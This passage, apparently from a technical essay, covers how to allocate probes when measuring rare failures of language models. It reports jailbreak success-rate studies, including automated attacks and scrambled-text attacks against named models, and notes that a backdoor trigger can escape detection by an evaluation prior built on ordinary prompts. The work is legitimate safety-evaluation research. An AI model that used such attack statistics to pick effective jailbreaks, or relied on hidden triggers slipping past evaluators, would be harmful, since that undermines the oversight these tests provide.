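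Some failures occur only when several features appear together. Three independent features that each appear in 10% of inputs occur together in one input in 1,000, so 2,000 random probes would include about two such inputs. These failures are nearly as hard to find as isolated ones, even though they have a simple description. How often language-model failures share features has to be measured.

### What adapting to the results can gain

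Researchers in *adaptive sensing* study how much a search for a few non-zero entries improves when earlier results guide later measurements. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) covers a setting close to probing single cells. Each measurement reads one entry with normally distributed noise, the entries are never negative, and the total precision is limited. The method uses part of the budget to measure every entry roughly, then discards those with negative readings. This removes about half of the zeros but few of the signals. It then repeats the process with the remaining entries, measuring them more precisely as their number shrinks.

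Without adaptation, signals must grow with the logarithm of the number of entries, n, to be reliably detectable. With distilled sensing, a constant strength is enough to detect that some signal exists. The required ratio of squared signal to noise variance falls by a factor of roughly log n, or about 10 for 20,000 entries. In a simulation with 16,384 entries, 128 of them non-zero, the method remained highly successful at a ratio of 8, where a single non-adaptive measurement did poorly. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) shows that, for detection, the method comes close to the best any adaptive procedure can achieve.

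The discarding step doesn't suit rare failures. A cell that fails on 10% of queries has a 59% chance of producing five clean responses in a row, so dropping every cell that starts with five clean probes would lose most of the failing ones. If clean cells never fail and the judge is perfect, there are also no false alarms to weed out. When the judge sometimes flags good responses, measuring suspicious cells repeatedly becomes useful in the way Haupt and colleagues intended.

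Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, prove that adaptation cannot always greatly improve estimates, even when each measurement can mix all the entries. They use a prior like the simplest spike-and-slab, in which each entry is either zero or one fixed positive value. Suppose k of the n entries are non-zero, and a two-stage plan uses half the measurements to find them and the other half to measure them. If the first stage always succeeded, the squared error could fall by a factor of about n/k, on top of a logarithmic gain. For signals near a critical strength, however, the search uses up the whole budget before it finds the right entries, and adaptation can reduce the error by at most the logarithmic factor. Above that strength, the error in their simulations falls rapidly toward what the second stage would achieve if the location were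 known in advance.

The gain from adaptation also depends on which measurements are possible. In *Constrained adaptive sensing*, Davenport, Massimino and colleagues (2015) consider measurements chosen from a fixed list. If every measurement on the list spreads its effort evenly over all the entries, as Fourier measurements do, the experimenter cannot concentrate on the entries that matter. Adaptation then brings no substantial improvement, however strong the signals are. Red teaming has the opposite constraint, since an evaluator can send every remaining probe to one cell but cannot check many cells with one probe.

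For probes, the critical strength is roughly one expected failure per failing cell during the first pass. Suppose 5% of 100 cells fail at a rate of 10%, and the evaluator spends half of the 2,000 probes on an even first pass. Each cell gets ten probes, which catches about 65% of the failing cells, or three of the five. Spending the other 1,000 probes on those three reduces the standard error of each rate from 9.5 to about 1.6 percentage points. With 10,000 cells and the same proportion failing, 1,000 single probes would reveal about five of the 500 failing cells. The evaluator could measure those five precisely, but the first pass would not show where the other 495 are.

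## Which Gaussian assumptions fail for learned systems

The IMSE formula needs only means, variances and covariances. A full Gaussian model also assumes that outcomes have normal noise of a known, constant size, that failure rates are normally distributed around the prior guess, that similar inputs have similar rates, and that the results don't affect how much uncertainty remains. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a language model. If only the shape of the distributions is wrong, the evaluator loses just the precision that a better estimate or an adaptive design could have added, but if the means, variances or covariances are wrong, the stated error is also wrong.

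### Constant, normal noise

If the noise has a known, constant variance σ², each probe adds the same amount of information, 1/σ², whatever the response. The evaluator can then compute the value of every probe in advance.

The variance of a yes/no outcome is p(1 − p), which depends on the rate the evaluator is trying to estimate. In the four-cell example, when the aim is a map of rates, the best allocation puts 720 of the 2,000 probes in cell D. Treating the noise as equal everywhere would put only 63 there and make the IMSE five times its minimum. A rough guess at each rate avoids most of this loss. If the evaluator guessed 0.02 for cell D instead of the true 0.2 and got the other cells right, the IMSE would be only 28% above the minimum, because the allocation depends on the square root of the variance.

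The same assumption causes errors in forecasts of how often a model succeeds when it gets many attempts. The usual method estimates success rates for small numbers of attempts and extends them with a regression line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that these estimates have unequal variances. By their formulas, 100 attempts at a problem with a 1% success rate give a standard deviation of 0.01 for the estimated chance of success in one attempt, but 0.48 for the chance of at least one success in 100. An ordinary regression gives both estimates the same weight. On jailbreak, mathematics and coding problems, its forecasts were poor and often rose above 100%.

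The evaluator can instead model the counts directly with a binomial distribution, which has the right variance at every rate and allows different numbers of probes in different cells. To check the design, the evaluator can recompute each σ_c from the pilot results and see whether the allocation changes much. A cell with no failures in 50 pilot probes shouldn't get a σ_c of zero, since it would then receive no more probes. The Jeffreys prior gives such a cell an estimated failure rate of about 1%.

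### Rates that vary normally around a mean

A normal prior describes the distribution of failure rates by its mean and variance, and makes the linear estimate the best possible one. Measured rates for language models look very different from a bell curve, with many close to zero and a few large.

A *beta distribution* can describe this pattern. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with mean α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used beta distributions for the failure probabilities of language models on coding and mathematics tasks. Feng, Liu and colleagues applied them to attacks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They tested 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench with every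 combination of three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges, making 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations.

The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 and those of β from 0.44 to 16.16. The table shows four of the fits, all using HarmBench's own judge. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write text that makes an attack succeed, and the other attack randomly scrambles letters and capitalisation. The last three columns are calculated from α and β. The final column gives the probability that a normal curve with the same mean and variance would assign to rates below 0 or above 1.

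| Attack and target | α | β | Mean success rate | Requests with a rate below 0.1% | Normal curve outside 0–100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 26% | 24% |
| Scrambled text, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 11% | 22% |
| Scrambled text, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 3% | 17% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44 | 0.67 | 68% | under 0.01% | 12% |

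Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeds more often on the first attempt, but scrambled text overtakes it by the fifteenth. The reason is the larger share of requests on which ADV-LLM almost never succeeds. If a request has success rate θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives approximately

share of requests still unbroken ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

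where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A smaller α means that the unbroken share falls more slowly.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests that would be broken at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A baseline that treated each request's observed rate as exact missed by 12.04 points, largely because it gave zero chance of success to any request that had not been broken in 100 attempts. For scrambled text against GPT-4.1-mini, the true figure was 92.6%, their beta forecast was 89.4% and the baseline forecast was 77.2%.

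The beta distribution passed goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests with observed rates near 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a spike at zero for requests that never fail, which is also the change needed for sparse failure rates. The test results did not reliably predict forecast accuracy. The two clearest failures had forecast errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points, while the largest error, 6 points, came from a combination that only narrowly failed.

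These figures are for attacks on two older models, so the parameters shouldn't serve as a prior for ordinary traffic. The shape is still informative, and for a design fixed in advance, it does less damage than one might expect. Suppose that the cells are independent and their rates follow a beta distribution. If the evaluator puts its mean and variance into the linear formula, along with the average outcome variance, the prior is worth exactly α + β probes. After K failures in n probes, the estimate is

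(K + α)/(n + α + β)

which is the exact posterior mean. The Gaussian formula therefore finds the best fixed design for these rates, even though they are not remotely normal.

Assuming that failure rates are Gaussian across cells does little harm if the variance is right, but the mean and variance are hard to estimate from a small pilot when failures are concentrated in a few cells. If 5% of cells fail at a rate of 10% and the rest never fail, a pilot that covers 20 cells has a 36% chance of missing every failing cell. The evaluator would then conclude that the rates hardly vary.

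### Repeating prompts to learn their spread

If a pilot uses every prompt only once, the evaluator also cannot distinguish prompts that always cause failures from prompts that sometimes do. To learn how failure rates vary between prompts, the evaluator has to repeat some of the prompts.

In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. But repeating requests makes the estimated average less precise. With m attempts per request, its variance is 1 + (m − 1)/(α + β + 1) times as large as it would be if every attempt used a different request. By the fits in the table, ten attempts at one request estimate the average as precisely as about 1.5 single attempts at different requests for ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, 2.8 for scrambled text against the same model and 6.4 for scrambled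 text against Llama-3.1-8B.

Repeating prompts is therefore worthwhile only if the evaluator also wants to know how much the risk grows when users try again. Similarly, measuring differences between cells requires several probes per cell, each with a fresh prompt.

### Prompts with very small rates

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why small success rates matter when a model gets many attempts. The chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k on any single problem, but the average over a benchmark often shrinks only as a power of k. They prove that, under mild conditions, a power law k^(−b) appears exactly when the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). For a beta distribution, b is the shape parameter α.

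The fitted exponents were between 0.256 and 0.492 for text jailbreaks of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and between 0.194 and 0.370 for seven open models from the Pythia family on mathematics problems. With an exponent of 0.256, about 55% of the prompts with a rate below 1 in 1,000 also have a rate below 1 in 10,000. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail, since every prompt broke it within the number of attempts allowed.

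Deployment traffic may not follow the same law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the law appears in benchmarks partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. For one response per prompt, the overall failure rate also depends mostly on the prompts with the highest failure rates, which are at the other end of the distribution.

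### Working on the logit scale

We can keep the convenience of a normal prior by applying it to the *logit* of the rate, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rate itself. No estimate of the rate can then fall below zero. For small rates, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, so a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about as much as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. A *logit-scale Gaussian process* gives every input x a normally distributed value f(x), correlates these values between similar inputs, and converts each one to a rate with p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). It then models each probe outcome as a yes/no draw with that rate.

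The posterior no longer has an exact formula, so the evaluator has to approximate it, for example with a normal distribution around the most probable values of f. The value of a probe also changes with the estimated rate, because each probe adds p(1 − p) units of information about the logit, which is very little when failures are rare. Reducing the standard error of the logit to 0.5 takes about four failures.

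The evaluator should still measure errors on the original probability scale. On the logit scale, mistaking a failure rate of 0.01% for 0.02% counts roughly as much as mistaking 10% for 20%. In the four-cell example with a vague prior, minimising the traffic-weighted squared error of the logits would therefore put about 1,802 probes in cell A and only two in cell D.

A normal distribution of logits also determines how common very high failure rates are, even though there may be little data on them. Suppose that a cell's median rate is 0.1% and its logit has a standard deviation of 2. The mean rate is then about 0.6%, six times the median. With the same median and a standard deviation of 2.5, the mean is 1.3%. Even if the evaluator knew the exact rates of 40 cells, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation would be 0.23, so these two values would be hard to tell apart. Most cells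 have similar rates under both, but the mean rate differs by a factor of two.

### Fitting the tail separately

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested how well a curve fitted to all prompts predicts the most dangerous ones. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents, they generated 100,000 prompts and computed each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful output. They converted this probability, p, to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).

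Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for much larger sets. Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the small set. Their alternative relies on *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. The theory implies that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The method fits this line to only the ten highest scores and extends it to predict the highest scores in the larger set. The table shows the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

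| Forecast | Normal fit to all scores | Line through the ten highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Share of prompts above a fixed probability | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in 10,000 to 500,000 responses | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The normal fit underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, and the tail fit did so in 34%. When the test set grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, the normal fit's error for the share of prompts above a fixed probability rose from 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten. A larger sample of ordinary prompts estimates the centre of the curve more precisely but doesn't correct its shape in the tail. The comparison between test-set sizes is not entirely fair, because the forecasts covered only behaviours that were still rare in the test set, so a larger test set meant predicting rarer events.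 The tail fit nevertheless improved slightly under the same conditions.

The evidence against the normal fit is strong for these questions, but the alternative is hard to use with a small budget. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model, without generating responses. When they estimated the probabilities from sampled responses, they needed at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. An evaluator with 2,000 yes/no results cannot identify the ten most dangerous prompts this way. The tail fit is also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to be the most dangerous in the test set, and even the better forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average.

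A beta distribution has the same weakness if its shape is wrong. Kazdan and colleagues note that, even with unlimited attempts on a fixed set of problems, its forecasts converge to the success rates of the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true rates. The evaluator can test for this by fitting the distribution to part of the pilot data and predicting the highest counts in the rest, but a small pilot may contain too few failures to show a problem.

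### Similar inputs and similar rates

A Gaussian process usually computes the correlation between two cells from the distance between their inputs, with a single setting for how quickly correlation falls with distance. This assumes that failure rates are equally smooth everywhere.

Failures have structure that an evaluator could use, although the wording of a prompt may not reveal it. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compared 18 models on 2,664 benchmark tasks and grouped the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed. Grouping them by the meaning of their text left 45% outside any cluster. Grouping them by which models had passed or failed each task left out 20%, and most of the clusters combined tasks from different benchmarks. Some of this advantage is automatic, because the second method treats tasks with the same pass/fail record as similar by definition.

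A test on models left out of the grouping is more convincing. It used the results of the most similar known model to predict which clusters a new model would mostly fail. The predictions had an AUC of 0.88 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the known models. However, more than half of the pass/fail records were missing, and Saban filled the gaps with averages. The failures were also common errors on benchmark tasks, not rare failures in deployment. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator should base correlations on earlier models' behavior, not only on the wording of the prompts.

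Failure rates from other models can also be misleading. In Saban's tests of longer conversations, one cluster contained 21 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the time and the four other models never failed. A prior based on those four would have put GPT-5.4's failure rate on these tasks near zero.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the scrambled-text attack succeeded in about 15% of attempts against GPT-4.1-mini, but 93% of the requests succeeded at least once in 1,000 attempts. So for most requests, some scrambled versions failed and others worked. Random decoding also contributed to this variation, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the wording.

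Eshra and colleagues remove random decoding, which makes the sudden changes easier to see. Their method starts from a point in a continuous space and rounds it to the nearest *tokens*, the word pieces a model reads. This divides the space into regions with straight edges, one for each sequence of tokens, and every point in a region gives the same response. The response can change completely at the border, so two points can be arbitrarily close together and have failure rates of 0 and 1.

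An extreme case is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour planted during training and set off by a trigger such as a rare phrase. Suppose that one cell contains ordinary prompts and another contains the same prompts with the trigger added. Because the texts are almost identical, the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.99. Both cells have a prior guess of 1%, a prior standard deviation of 2 percentage points and an outcome variance of 0.01. After 500 probes without a failure in the ordinary cell and none in the triggered cell, the formula estimates a failure rate of 0.06% for the triggered cell, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, even though the true rate could be 100%.

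The evaluator can guard against this by adding an independent component to each cell's prior, so that probing other cells never removes all the uncertainty about it. If half of the prior variance is independent, the correlation between cells cannot exceed 0.5. In the backdoor example, the standard deviation for the triggered cell would then be at least 1.75 points, which better reflects how little the evaluator knows about it. That still wouldn't cover a failure rate of 100%, and no prior based on ordinary prompts can reveal an unknown trigger. The evaluator could instead allow correlations only within groups of cells that share a plausible cause of failure, or let the smoothness differ between groups.

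A pilot can test whether the assumed correlations are realistic. The evaluator leaves out some probed cells, predicts their results from the others, and divides each squared error by the variance the Gaussian model predicted, including the noise in the held-out results. The average of these ratios should be close to 1. A much larger value means the predicted variances are too small.

Such a test needs many probes when failures are rare. Suppose the evaluator uses the whole budget of 2,000 probes on 20 pairs of neighbouring cells, with 50 probes in each cell and the same prior and outcome variances as above. If the true correlation is 0.8, the estimated covariance will average about 2.4 standard errors above zero. That is enough to suggest some correlation, but not to distinguish 0.8 from 0.5. The pilot would also provide no information about triggers absent from its prompts.

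### Uncertainty that does not depend on the results

The uncertainty that remains after yes/no outcomes depends on the results, as the earlier examples with beta and spike-and-slab priors showed. The fits to jailbreak data show the same effect. For scrambled text against Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted beta distribution gives a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points after 20 attempts with no successes and 5.7 points after 20 attempts with four. The Gaussian formula gives 3.7 points in both cases.

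To check whether the design is worth adapting, the evaluator can compute the design for the remaining budget twice, once using the pilot results and once using only the number of pilot probes. If the two designs are similar, there is little reason to adapt.

Kazdan and colleagues give a case in which the best allocation depends strongly on the unknown rates. To estimate the average chance of at least one success in k attempts, they show that, for a simple estimator, the number of attempts on a problem with success rate p should be proportional to

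√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1))

For k = 1, this is Neyman allocation with equal weights. For k = 1,000, the largest share of attempts goes to problems with a success rate near 1 in 2,000. Since nobody knows these rates in advance, the method always tries the problem with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. In simulations with one very hard problem among many easy ones, this did much better than an equal split. On the real data, the benefit of the allocation was hard to separate from that of the beta model.

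Choosing probes in response to earlier results doesn't invalidate a fit based on the likelihood, the probability of the observed outcomes under the model. If the choice depends only on past results, it multiplies the likelihood by the same factor for every value of α and β, so the best-fitting values don't change. This assumes each attempt is a fresh draw with a fixed success rate, so it doesn't cover attackers who rewrite their prompts after each refusal, because the success rate then differs between attempts.

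### The case for a Gaussian starting design

A Gaussian design gives a standard error before the first probe, which can look misleadingly precise even when it depends almost entirely on guessed correlations. That is a good reason not to report the standard error, but the formula can still be used to decide where to probe.

The evaluator can use the Gaussian model to allocate queries and then estimate each cell's rate from that cell's results alone. In the earlier two-cell example, where the evaluator wrongly assumes a correlation of 0.8, these separate estimates have a total error of 0.0004, slightly more than the 0.00036 for estimates that borrow from the other cell. Their stated error is still correct, because it doesn't depend on the correlation. If the correlation really is 0.8, the separate estimates have almost twice the error of the estimates that borrow.

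The evaluator can make separate estimates only for cells that receive probes. The optimal design often leaves many cells without probes, and the evaluator must rely on the prior for those. A minimum number of probes per cell, or a reserve of random traffic, therefore protects against wrong correlations as well as wrong guesses about quiet cells.

Gaussian designs also take little compute to produce and test. Without using any probes, the evaluator can simulate thousands of sets of failure rates from a beta distribution, a spike-and-slab prior or a logit-scale Gaussian process, generate yes/no results for each, and measure the design's actual error. If the design does well under all the plausible models, it doesn't matter that it was derived from Gaussian assumptions. If it does badly under one of them, the evaluator can widen the prior or spread the probes more evenly before using any of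 the budget. These simulations can only test the kinds of failure the evaluator thinks to include, so part of the first batch should still go to cells where the statistical model predicts nothing of interest.

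## Spending the budget in stages

Allocating the whole budget before the first probe requires guessing how much outcomes vary in each cell. An evaluator who spends the budget in stages can replace these guesses with results from earlier stages. But a small first stage often produces no failures, and using earlier results to choose where later probes go biases the estimates.

### The procedure

1. Sort the inputs into cells and estimate each cell's share of traffic from logs.
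2. Set aside a random reserve, such as 200 of 2,000 probes, to draw from ordinary traffic whatever the other results are.
3. Run a pilot with the same number of probes in every cell.
4. Estimate each cell's failure rate with *shrinkage*, which moves the observed share of failures toward a prior guess, especially when the cell has had few probes. With K failures in n probes, a common estimate is (K + sm)/(n + s), which counts the guess m as if it came from s extra probes.
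5. Use these estimates to compute the best allocation of the whole budget for the chosen aim. Subtract the probes each cell has already had, and send the next batch to the cells that are still below their targets.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

The even pilot gives every cell some probes before the results start to determine where probes go. Saban found that such coverage matters most when the budget is small. His sampling rule first aims for three tasks in every cluster of related failures, then divides the rest according to cluster size. With 50 tasks, the rule ranked a new model's weaknesses much more accurately than random sampling did (a rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.34). With 500, the two were almost equal, and a rule that chose the most uncertain tasks beat both.

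### When the pilot finds nothing

Suppose the evaluator in the four-cell example wants the overall failure rate and runs a pilot of 100 probes per cell. A typical pilot finds no failures in A or B, one in C and 20 in D. The observed failure rates in A and B are zero, so the estimated variances of their outcomes are also zero. A rule that plugs these estimates into Neyman allocation will assign no more probes to either cell, although A has 90% of the traffic. About 90% of pilots of this size find no failures in either A or B.

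The final estimate then leaves out both cells. It averages 0.00058, while the true rate is 0.00075, and its stated standard error is only 0.00006. Even if A's true failure rate were ten times higher, the pilot would most likely find no failures there, and the estimate would be the same.

Pilots with no failures are common even with far more probes. Reichherzer and colleagues drew 1,024 responses for each of 49 coding targets and saw no failures on 30 of the targets.

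*Pseudo-counts* solve this problem by adding a small imaginary result to each cell's data. The Jeffreys estimate, for example, adds half a failure and one probe. It gives A an estimated rate of 0.5% after the pilot, so A keeps receiving probes. The table compares the final allocations after the typical pilot. The standard errors use the true failure rates and treat each allocation as fixed in advance.

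| Rule | A | B | C | D | Standard error, overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed rates only | 100 | 100 | 1,244 | 556 | 0.00094 |
| Pseudo-counts, one reallocation | 1,653 | 147 | 100 | 100 | 0.00036 |
| Pseudo-counts, many small reallocations | 1,440 | 287 | 173 | 100 | 0.00032 |
| Neyman allocation with known rates | 1,275 | 358 | 254 | 113 | 0.00032 |

The first rule does worse than plain random sampling, which has a standard error of 0.00061. With a single reallocation, the pseudo-counts cause too many probes to go to A, because half a failure in 101 probes is a high rate for such a large cell. Small batches correct this because A's estimated rate falls as clean results accumulate, and the other cells then get a larger share of the probes. The third row assumes that A and B stay clean throughout, as they would in about two thirds of runs.

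The half failure works well in this example, but an evaluator with logs or results from an earlier model can choose better pseudo-counts. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) takes them from a regression fitted to all the test scenarios at once. The regression predicts each scenario's failure probability from features such as whether the task involves a payment, and the prediction counts as two extra trials of that scenario. Failures in one scenario therefore raise the estimates for similar scenarios that have had no trials.

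They use these estimates to search for failures with *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random failure rate from each scenario's posterior, multiplies it by a score for the harm a failure would do, and runs the scenario with the highest result. They replayed it on 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o airline agent in 70 scenarios. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the harm-weighted failures that a perfect search could have found, compared with 25% for an even split. The shared regression contributed little, since the same method without it reached 82%. Failures were also common, occurring in at least a quarter of all trials, so a few trials per scenario were informative.

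### What bandit theory guarantees

In a *bandit problem*, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns about them along the way. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (Yu, Zhai and Sra, 2019) treats allocating test labels as a bandit problem, in which a label's payoff is how much it reduces the variance of the overall estimate. The *regret* is the expected variance minus the smallest variance possible if the rates were known.

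Their first algorithm, explore-then-commit, spends a fixed fraction of the budget evenly across cells, then places each remaining label where it is estimated to reduce variance the most. Their second adds a bonus to each cell's estimated variance, and the bonus shrinks as the cell receives more labels. Both have a regret of order k log n/n² for k cells and n labels, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor. Since the smallest possible variance falls only as 1/n, the extra variance from not knowing the rates eventually becomes negligible by comparison. Early mistakes have little lasting effect because later labels can make up for them.

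This guarantee is not very informative when the budget is small and failures are rare. For four cells and 2,000 probes, k log n/n² is about 0.0000076, which is 76 times the smallest possible variance in the example. The bound also has an unspecified constant. To simplify their proofs, Yu and colleagues assume that no cell's variance is close to zero, though they say the main results hold without this assumption. But explore-then-commit uses the observed variance unadjusted, so it would stop probing cell A if the pilot found no failures there.

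The bonus in an older algorithm, MC-UCB, works in nearly the same way as pseudo-counts. Carpentier and Munos introduced it in 2011, and *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (2012) gives the steps. At each step, it probes the cell with the largest value of

(w_c/n_c) × (s_c + A/√n_c)

where s_c is the observed standard deviation and A is a constant. In a cell without failures, s_c is zero and only the bonus A/√n_c remains. The Jeffreys estimate gives such a cell a standard deviation of about 0.71/√n_c, so it acts like a bonus with A = 0.71.

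If no cell has produced a failure yet, this rule allocates probes in proportion to w_c^(2/3). In the four-cell example, it allocates 1,550, 309, 114 and 26 probes, and the standard error is only 12% above the minimum. The rule works well here because the smaller cells have higher failure rates, which is plausible for unusual traffic but not guaranteed.

*Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration* (2013) gives an error bound for MC-UCB whose extra term falls as n^(−4/3), and notes that the bound is optimal in the worst case. For the four cells and 2,000 probes, that term is about seven times the smallest possible variance, even if its constant is 1. At this budget, the evaluator would learn more from simulating the procedure on plausible failure rates than from either bound.

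### Using another model to form the cells

*Active testing* estimates a model's average error on a large pool of inputs by labelling a well-chosen few. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pilot with a cheaper *surrogate* model, such as GPT-5.4 Nano when the target is GPT-5.4. The surrogate answers every input ten times. For each input, the method computes the *semantic entropy* of the answers, which is zero if all ten mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge.

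Inputs with zero entropy form one cell, and the rest form four cells of equal size, ordered by entropy. Each cell h, containing N_h inputs, then gets a number of labels proportional to

N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

where p_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation of the target's errors. The offset of 0.75 keeps labels going to cells where the surrogate always agrees with itself. Within each cell, every input has the same chance of selection, and the final estimate weights the cells by size, so it is unbiased however poor the surrogate is.

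Liu and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks of academic and visual questions, repeating the sampling 3,000 times for each budget. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than under uniform sampling. Matching the precision of uniform sampling took 15% to 28% fewer labels, or 22.9% fewer on average. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 labels chosen uniformly.

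In a separate comparison on the benchmark MMLU-Redux, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the squared error of uniform sampling, surrogate-based allocation had 83.7%, and Neyman allocation with the target's true standard deviations had 82.8%. Using the surrogate therefore achieved nearly all of the possible reduction in squared error. The reduction was small because model errors are common on these benchmarks, and when error rates are moderate everywhere, the standard deviations differ little between cells.

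The large offset also limits how much the surrogate can change the allocation. The square root is at most 0.5, so the most uncertain cell gets at most 1.25/0.75, or 1.67, times as many labels per input as the most certain one. In the four-cell example, Neyman allocation gives D 40 times as many probes per unit of traffic as A. Adding 0.75 to the true standard deviations would change the allocation to 1,790, 164, 40 and 6 probes, which is almost proportional to traffic. The standard error would be 0.00052, compared with 0.00058 for proportional allocation and 0.00032 for Neyman.

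Smaller offsets might suit rare failures better, although Liu and colleagues found little difference between offsets of 0.5 and 1 on their data. A surrogate may also be less useful here. It shows which questions are difficult, but a rare harmful response may come from a quirk of the target model that a smaller model doesn't share.

Earlier active-testing methods choose individual inputs with unequal probabilities and weight each result to compensate. Liu and colleagues adapted one such estimator, called LURE, to written answers, and it did no better than uniform sampling. They first suspected the uncertainty signal. It measured the surrogate's uncertainty about individual words, so it treated two phrasings of the same answer as a disagreement. But LURE also failed with semantic entropy, so they concluded that the weights were the problem.

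LURE rarely selects inputs the surrogate is confident about. If it does select one and the target gets it wrong, the error gets a very large weight. An input with one twentieth of the average chance of selection would count about 20 times as much as an average one. Liu and colleagues found that such mismatches between surrogate and target were systematic and that a few could dominate the estimate. Their own method avoids extreme weights, but this may be partly because the offset limits the ratio between any two weights to 1.67.

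Using cells doesn't guarantee a precise estimate either. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small model that classified reviews as positive or negative and was wrong on about 8% to 11% of them. With 200 tests, their version of stratified sampling, guided by the model's confidence, found 70 to 79 errors, while random sampling found 17 to 22. But it gave the least accurate estimates of the error rate, and random sampling gave some of the most accurate. On a set of 3,000 film reviews, a method called DeepEST found about 72 errors without losing much accuracy.

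### Prompts that pass the first round

An evaluator can also stage the budget by prompt, testing many prompts a few times and then returning to some of them. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) did this in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* with all 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a benchmark of requests that touch on risks named in laws and company policies. They drew five responses per prompt from each of two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and then ran a separate test with 150 new responses per prompt.

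| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed at least once in 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The thirtyfold increase in responses barely changed the aggregate rate, because five responses to each of 5,694 prompts had already given 28,470 results. It did, however, reveal hundreds of prompts that had looked safe but could fail. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five tests and a 22% chance of passing all 150. The extra responses are therefore useful mainly to a developer who wants to fix particular prompts.

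Broadwater and Broadwater then tested whether the first round could predict which clean prompts would fail later. They trained a classifier on the five-response results, using features of each prompt's wording and meaning, and never used it to score a prompt from a group of related requests in its training data. The top-ranked tenth of Qwen's clean prompts contained 25.4% of the later failures, where a random tenth would contain 10%. Of the 493 prompts in that top tenth, 201 failed, compared with about 79 expected by chance. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 18.7% of the later failures.

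A much simpler method did almost as well for Qwen. It ranked clean prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had failed, and the top tenth contained 24% of the later failures. Ranking by length did worse than chance. These results support using similarity between prompts to guide the next batch, though most of the later failures were outside the top tenth.

Judge errors could account for some of the 790. The automated judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that produced only safe responses would get at least one flag in 150 responses. The low figure for Gemma suggests that false flags were rarer than that, at least on Gemma's responses. Still, eight of the 84 Gemma prompts that failed in the first round never failed in the second, so some of the first flags may have been false.

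The evaluator can use the ranking to form new cells, as long as the low-ranked cells keep some probes.

### Gaussian-process surrogates

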